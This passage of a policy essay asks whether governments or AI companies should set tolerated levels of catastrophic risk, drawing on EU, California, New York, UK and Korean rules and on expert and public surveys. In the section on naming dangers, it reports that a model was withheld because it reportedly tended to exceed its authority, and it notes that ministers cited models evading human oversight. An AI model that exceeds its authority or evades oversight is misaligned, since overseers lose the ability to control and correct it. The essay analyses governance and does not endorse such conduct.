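The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable" and went further towards a common level. Companies were to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". Such guidance would have given a public authority direct influence over the level for the first time.

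This provision was later dropped. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company would compare its risk analysis with acceptance criteria it had defined in advance. LexisNexis summarised the task as separating risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. The final Code keeps this approach and does not require tiers to be comparable between companies. Signatories must still interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the AI Office might be able to recommend a level later, but the Code no longer includes the expectation that it will.

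The final Code also dropped the duty to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable. Under the third draft, companies were to reduce risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final version has no equivalent of ALARP. Safety mitigations need only ensure that the risks are acceptable, so a company can stop once it has met its own criteria.

The list of dangers also shrank. The first draft had six, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The second had five and moved automated research under loss of human oversight. Discrimination then dropped out of the mandatory list. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the AI Act itself names harmful bias and threats to privacy among the risks of these models. Under the final Code, companies must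 consider both as examples when looking for further risks, but may conclude that neither is systemic.

One provision became firmer. In the third draft, the comparison with the acceptance criteria would only "inform" a company's decision whether to proceed. The final Code forbids the company to proceed unless it has found the risks acceptable.

### California counts deaths and dollars

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The legislature had passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

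The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

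The law also restricts how the harm can come about. As the California Assembly set out the definition in September 2025, the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident in which the model helps with CBRN weapons, carries out a crime or cyberattack autonomously, or escapes human control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives a broader definition, listing these three and mass casualties or $1 billion in damage as four separate kinds of catastrophic risk. The statutory definition excludes a model that escapes control without endangering anyone. It also excludes 10,000 unrelated ransomware attacks that cost $200,000 each, although together they would cause $2 billion of damage.

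The death toll in California's law is almost the same as in HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, but the law has no likelihood limit like HSE's 1 in 5,000 a year. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude fanciful or negligible risks, but they don't set the level of material risk at which a developer has to stop.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, they must describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they decide whether their mitigations are adequate. CalMatters notes that they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. One company could estimate that its model adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people, another could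 estimate that its model adds one in a million, and both could release their models and comply with the law.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold and then releases one, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in this group. The law may also discourage companies from making precise promises, because a promise never to add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe is easier to enforce than a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

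### New York drops its bar on unreasonable risk

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It prohibited frontier models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

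American courts have long applied the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases without a numerical threshold. They often weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose releasing a model adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A court would probably consider it unreasonable to omit a safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and removes most of that risk. It might excuse omitting one that costs $10 million. This test has the same weakness as ALARP without an upper limit, but it would have let someone other than the developer decide.

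MultiState read the bill differently, as barring a release only if the developer itself determined that the risk was unreasonable. On that reading, a company that honestly but wrongly judged its model safe would have broken no rule. Hunton describes the prohibition without that condition, so the attorney general could have contested the company's judgement in court. Future of Privacy Forum noted that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, this could have excluded many catastrophes, since an event with a one in 10,000 chance is not probable.

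Governor Kathy Hochul proposed what City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite of New York's RAISE Act. Legislative leaders strengthened her version in negotiations but agreed to largely follow California's wording. The negotiators removed the ban on unreasonable risk (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki). Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

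The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that enforcement will begin in January 2027.

New York's Act kept a provision creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules, charge developers fees and publish an annual report on AI safety. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must describe their safety plans in detail and publish a justification within 30 days of changing them. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that they must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.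 If its rule-making power extends that far, the office could ask developers to state the probability of catastrophe they are willing to accept, which would make companies' limits comparable without setting a limit for them.

### What audits could add

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have introduced audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. New York's original RAISE bill also required auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState expected campaigners to keep pressing for them. Illinois' SB 315 does provide for audits.

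An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests in its framework and applied the safeguards it promised. This is valuable because outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word for it. But if the framework allows a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, a company that stays within that limit passes the audit. The auditor would need a standard from the legislature or a regulator to find the limit itself too lax.

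The White House accord of 29 September 2026 raises the same problem. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Companies use similar arrangements for their finances, where auditors can check the accounts against published accounting standards, but no equivalent standard exists for how much risk a frontier model may pose.

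### The two Seoul hosts

The UK has not put the Seoul commitments into law and has no statutory threshold for frontier AI, whether defined as a capability or as a probability. In July 2024, two months after the summit, a new government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

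South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places safety duties on companies that train an AI system using more compute than a threshold the government sets by decree. These companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

Compute determines only which companies have these duties, and the Act does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. The ministry can specify how companies carry out and report their assessments, so it could require a common format for risk estimates, which would let it compare companies.

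## Whether governments should have set the level

California and New York have fixed an amount of harm in law, and the EU's Code of Practice lists dangers that companies must examine, but none of them limits how probable a catastrophe may be. Whether governments should have decided more in May 2024 depends on which part of the decision one means. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. Governments could have fixed any of these for the companies by naming the dangers that need a threshold, stating how much harm counts as severe, or setting the highest probability of that harm that the public should have to tolerate.

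### Naming the dangers

This would have been the easiest of the three. According to Koessler and colleagues, the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then focused on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had proposed red lines on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Governments could have copied the overlap into the Seoul text as a minimum list without new research.

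A minimum list would have changed some frameworks. Cohere, for example, would have had to address biological weapons as well as the more common harms it chose. The list would have made no difference to the eight signatories that had published no framework.

Governments should have included a list of intolerable risks, despite the objection that one written in 2024 would have dated quickly. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra seems to support that objection, because the model reportedly tended to exceed its authority, and OpenAI's framework set no High or Critical level for that fault. But the day after the companies signed, ministers gave a model's tendency to evade human oversight as an example of a severe risk, which is close to the same fault. On this point, a list based on what governments knew in 2024 would have been ahead of OpenAI's framework two years later.

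### Fixing the amount of harm

Governments could have agreed in Seoul on how many deaths count as a catastrophe, because that decision doesn't require understanding AI models. HSE had already set a figure for industrial accidents, and California's legislature later set one for AI without relying on any discovery about the technology.

Raman and colleagues want regulators to "explicitly establish acceptable harm severity levels for society" and developers to keep their models within them. Every company would then estimate risk against the same levels of harm. If one company estimates the chance of an attack that kills 50 people and another the chance of one that kills 10,000, an outsider cannot tell which is taking more risk.

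The figure would have suited some harms better than others. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with deaths, which are relatively easy to count, and developing measures for discrimination, disinformation and social disruption later, without neglecting these harms in the meantime. A figure for deaths would still have let companies accept any probability of causing them. It would have been feasible in 2024 and useful for comparison, but it would not by itself have made any model safer.

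### The case for a public limit on probability

Setting the tolerated probability is much harder, and most of the disagreement about who should decide concerns this part.

The argument from legitimacy is that the people who bear a risk should choose how much of it to bear. A customer who finds a model too dangerous can stop using it, but someone killed in a pandemic that a terrorist started with the model's help never had that choice. Koessler and colleagues, who advise companies to set their own risk thresholds for now, still call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". A public authority can also give some people more protection than others. In the United States, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where vulnerable people gather, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

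People inside and outside the AI industry also react differently to the same risk estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people in an AI lab may say "a 10% chance of doom" to mean that they are enormously uncertain, whereas almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

However, legitimacy is only a partial argument for having national governments set the limit. A limit set by US legislators would bind most of the leading developers, but people in Nigeria or Indonesia would bear the risk without having voted for those legislators.

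A second argument is that developers profit from a high limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer could lose no more than its own value of $100 billion. On average, the developer gains from the release as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2%:

2/100 = 2%

If customers would gain another $8 billion beyond what they pay, the total benefit to society is $10 billion, and society gains only if the chance is below 1%:

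10/1,000 = 1%

The developer would therefore accept twice as much risk as society should. But if customers gained $28 billion instead of $8 billion, society's break-even point would rise to 3%, and the developer would be too cautious. The developer's limit can be too high or too low because it leaves out most of the harm and most of the benefit.

Governments have interests of their own, such as tax revenue, military advantage and national prestige. A government that wants its companies to win a race may choose a lax limit too. Unlike a company, however, it can be voted out, and courts can review its decisions.

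Companies' separate limits are also hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a score of zero for quantifying risk tolerance to Google DeepMind's framework, which refers only to a "heightened risk of severe harm". Nobody can tell from wording like this whether one company tolerates more risk than another, or how much they tolerate in total.

Limits set by governments might also differ from one another. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the British authority called a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss authority set that threshold at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Separate national limits for AI would have been public and precise,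 but companies in different countries might still have faced very different rules, which only a joint decision would have avoided.

Finally, competition can push companies to raise their limits, as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause shows. Raman and colleagues hope that competition could also lead developers to outdo each other's safety cases, to reassure business customers and reduce their liability. This might work for faults that harm the customers themselves, such as a model that leaks their data. It is less likely to work for a pandemic, because a customer gains very little from paying more to protect strangers. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 shows that a company can still hold back under pressure, though its competitors had no obligation to follow.

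### The case against

The usual objection to a government-set limit is that the science was too immature. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide a release, and later estimates have differed by a factor of ten or more. That unreliability doesn't justify letting companies choose the limit, but it does affect what a limit can be used for. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold must not deploy the model at all, and a government would have needed good estimates to justify such a severe consequence.

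Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice involves difficult value judgements, including how much to value a human life or future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty, but note that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They therefore see the difficulty as a reason to begin the public discussion early.

Another objection is that developers had the relevant knowledge. They knew their models best, but governments had the intelligence about likely attackers, so neither could have estimated the risk well alone. Knowing how a model works also gives a developer no special insight into how much danger the public should accept.

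Governments might also have fixed the wrong measure. Thresholds based on training compute show how this can happen. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order of 2023 imposed duties above 10²⁶. Developers have since found ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed number covers the wrong models over time. President Trump rescinded the American order on 20 January 2025, before its threshold had time to become outdated.

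A limit on the probability of harm would probably have stayed useful for longer, because it does not depend on how developers build models or which safeguards they use. The number could still have been wrong, but governments could have set a date to review it.

The last objection is that a stricter text would have lost signatories. This is a plausible inference, since even the companies with detailed policies had not stated a tolerated probability, but no participant appears to have said it publicly. Losing some signatories might have mattered less than it seems, because a signature from a company that never published a framework did little for safety. But having Chinese and American companies sign the same document had some diplomatic value, even though none of the Chinese signatories went on to publish a framework. Governments could have added an optional annex in which willing companies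 stated a probability, without losing the other signatories.

### What experts wanted

The Berkeley paper by Raman and colleagues reports that 51–78% of experts in a 2024 study agreed on the need for third parties to set intolerable-risk thresholds. The experts were answering a different question, so the figure is weaker evidence of support for outside limits than it appears.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. One measure was a set of red lines for risk or capabilities, drawn by a third party such as a regulator or a standards body, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them. Between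 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk. They were not asked whether a third party or the company should draw the lines.

The researchers also told the experts to imagine that the law demanded each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions remove most of the practical objections to a public limit. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement does not necessarily mean that an expert supports adopting the measure.

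Only 76 of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and only about six of them worked in industry. The Berkeley paper also reports that almost 97% considered an immediate halt technically feasible, but in the original survey that figure covers everyone who did not mark the measure "not feasible", including any who had no view. In written comments, multiple experts doubted that companies would stop when a competitor might overtake them. They thought thresholds would be more helpful for weapons and infrastructure than for bias or harm to democracy.

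In a survey run in September and October 2024 and published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues asked AI experts who should set thresholds. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, and between 126 and 128 answered this question. They rated each option from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
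|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts agreed least with leaving thresholds to the companies, as governments did in Seoul. Adding a promise that governments would take over later hardly improved the score. The experts seem to have worried mainly about self-interest, because they agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks (+1.44).

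The preference for panels is harder to interpret because almost everyone can support a panel that includes their own side, and the question did not specify who would decide if the panel disagreed. The question also covered thresholds in general, so although an expert could reasonably want engineers to set capability thresholds and a parliament to set the tolerated probability, the survey did not offer that combination.

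The survey is more informative about what a limit should do. The experts agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (+1.25) and that a company should further examine any model that exceeds a risk threshold (+1.49). They were neutral on average about a strict rule forbidding deployment (0.00), mainly because they did not trust the estimates. This suggests that many of them would have accepted a provisional public limit that triggered closer scrutiny in 2024, even if they would not have accepted a ban. Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

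### What the public would tolerate

AI experts don't necessarily know what risks other people will tolerate. The experts surveyed wanted input from the public (+0.66), but less than from academics (+1.43). They were neutral about basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02), which is partly how HSE set its figures.

The most direct evidence comes from Australia, where the University of Queensland (2026) reported that 80% of people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would even support a delay of 50 years. The university compared the public's tolerance with the estimates of forecasters with good records, who put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% to 12%. It judged that even 2% is far more than the public will tolerate.

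A 2% chance spread evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100 is about 1 in 3,700 a year. This is higher than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single industrial activity that could kill 50 or more people, and the forecasters were probably thinking of much larger disasters. On these figures, a government that applied the British limit to AI as a whole would already have had to call the risk intolerable.

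Answers to such questions warrant some caution. People give up nothing by supporting a delay in a survey, and no government could promise that ten years would reduce the risk by exactly that much. Respondents to the question about delay also chose which of two futures they preferred, rather than stating the highest risk they would accept.

American voters' priorities are another reason for caution. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. If people rarely vote on the subject, a government faces little pressure to set a strict limit or enforce one. This weakens the argument that voters would correct a government that chose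 badly, though it does not make the companies' choice more legitimate.

### A limit from governments, proof from developers

A middle course would divide the work between governments, which have the authority, and developers, which have the knowledge. Governments would set an amount of harm and the highest probability of it they would tolerate. Developers would work out which capabilities could take a model past that limit, choose the safeguards and prove that the remaining risk was low enough. Koessler and colleagues describe a version of this, and Raman and colleagues propose that states decide how much harm to tolerate while developers demonstrate safety.

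Here is how it might work, with invented figures. A parliament decides that the AI industry as a whole may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people. A regulator divides this equally among five developers, so each may add 1 in 50,000. The intelligence services estimate that terrorists make one attempt every two years. Each developer's models may then raise an attempt's chance of success by no more than:

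1/50,000 ÷ 0.5 = 1/25,000

The developer turns this into a capability threshold, tests its model and submits a safety case. If the intelligence services had estimated five attempts a year instead, the permitted increase would have been ten times smaller, at 1 in 250,000.

Because the state supplies the estimate of attempts, a developer can no longer make its model look safer by assuming a low one. However, the intelligence services would have to be willing to share, at least with the regulator, a figure they normally keep secret.

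Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators would still need "a lot of effort and expertise" to verify compliance, because they would have to examine each company's estimates case by case and perhaps produce their own. Raman and colleagues propose building this capacity in AI safety institutes and existing regulators. They also admit that making a safety case for a general-purpose model is not straightforward, since its capabilities can interact and new properties can emerge in use.

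Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues were lukewarm about this division. The closest option, in which governments might set outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds, scored −0.03. Participants outside the private sector agreed that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (+0.70), but those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). This is a practical obstacle because companies would have to derive the capability thresholds.

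Governments were right not to impose a binding number in May 2024, because none had the staff to run such a system and the number would have rested on estimates that nobody could check. But without better science, they could still have declared that the tolerated probability was a public decision, appointed a body to propose a figure by a certain date, and asked companies to report their own estimates in the meantime. The case for these steps has since grown stronger, because ministers made a looser promise to work on thresholds but produced no proposal, and the companies did not state a tolerated probability on their own.

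Starting early would also have helped with the shortage of expertise. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that governments, researchers and civil society grade companies' frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, using 21 indicators. It argues that regulators may want to start immediately because the necessary skills will take time to develop. A regulator that had graded frameworks since 2024 would be better prepared to judge a safety case in 2026.

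### Proposals for standard risk tiers

Governments could also have standardised the scale before choosing a limit on it. Several organisations have proposed sorting AI models into common tiers, with stricter duties in the higher ones. They disagree about what should determine a model's tier, which affects what a government would need to know. The last column of the table is an inference from each proposal's design.

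| Proposal | What determines the tier | What the tiers are for | Expertise a state would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Level of risk, on a common scientific basis | Comparing developers and adding up their risks | Risk modelling and intelligence about likely attackers |
| Future of Life Institute | How dangerous a system could be, from narrow systems upwards | Deciding which systems need registration, approval or a safety case | Engineers who can judge a safety plan before training starts |
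| The Future Society | How general a model's capabilities are, approximated by training compute | Giving more general models more duties | Auditors who can check compute records |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* comes closest to supplying the missing level of risk. It says that the variety in companies' practices has encouraged experiments but made it hard to see the overall risk or each developer's contribution to it. The initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the foundations of a "gold standard", which it says will need further work. This proposal demands the most expertise, because a regulator using such tiers would have to estimate risks itself or check the developers' estimates.

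Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, a developer might have to register a potentially dangerous system or get approval for its safety plan before training it, then submit a safety case before deployment. Requiring approval before training would give a government more power than any of the 2025 and 2026 laws does. Officials would also have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Some experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey doubted that anyone could forecast a model's capabilities well enough before training.

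The compute tiers in The Future Society's *Heavy is the head that wears the crown* would have been the quickest to apply, because compute is a major cost and developers know in advance how much they will use. The Future Society considers generality a fairly good predictor of risk and would replace compute when better measures become available. But the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that compute should not determine by itself whether a model's risk is unacceptable (+1.20). A regulator can use compute tiers to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which ones to stop.

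The proposals that need the least expertise also measure harm least directly. A government with few specialists could have begun with compute tiers in 2024, used them to decide which companies must submit risk estimates, and moved to tiers based on risk as its staff learned to check those estimates. It would then still have had to decide which risk tier to prohibit.
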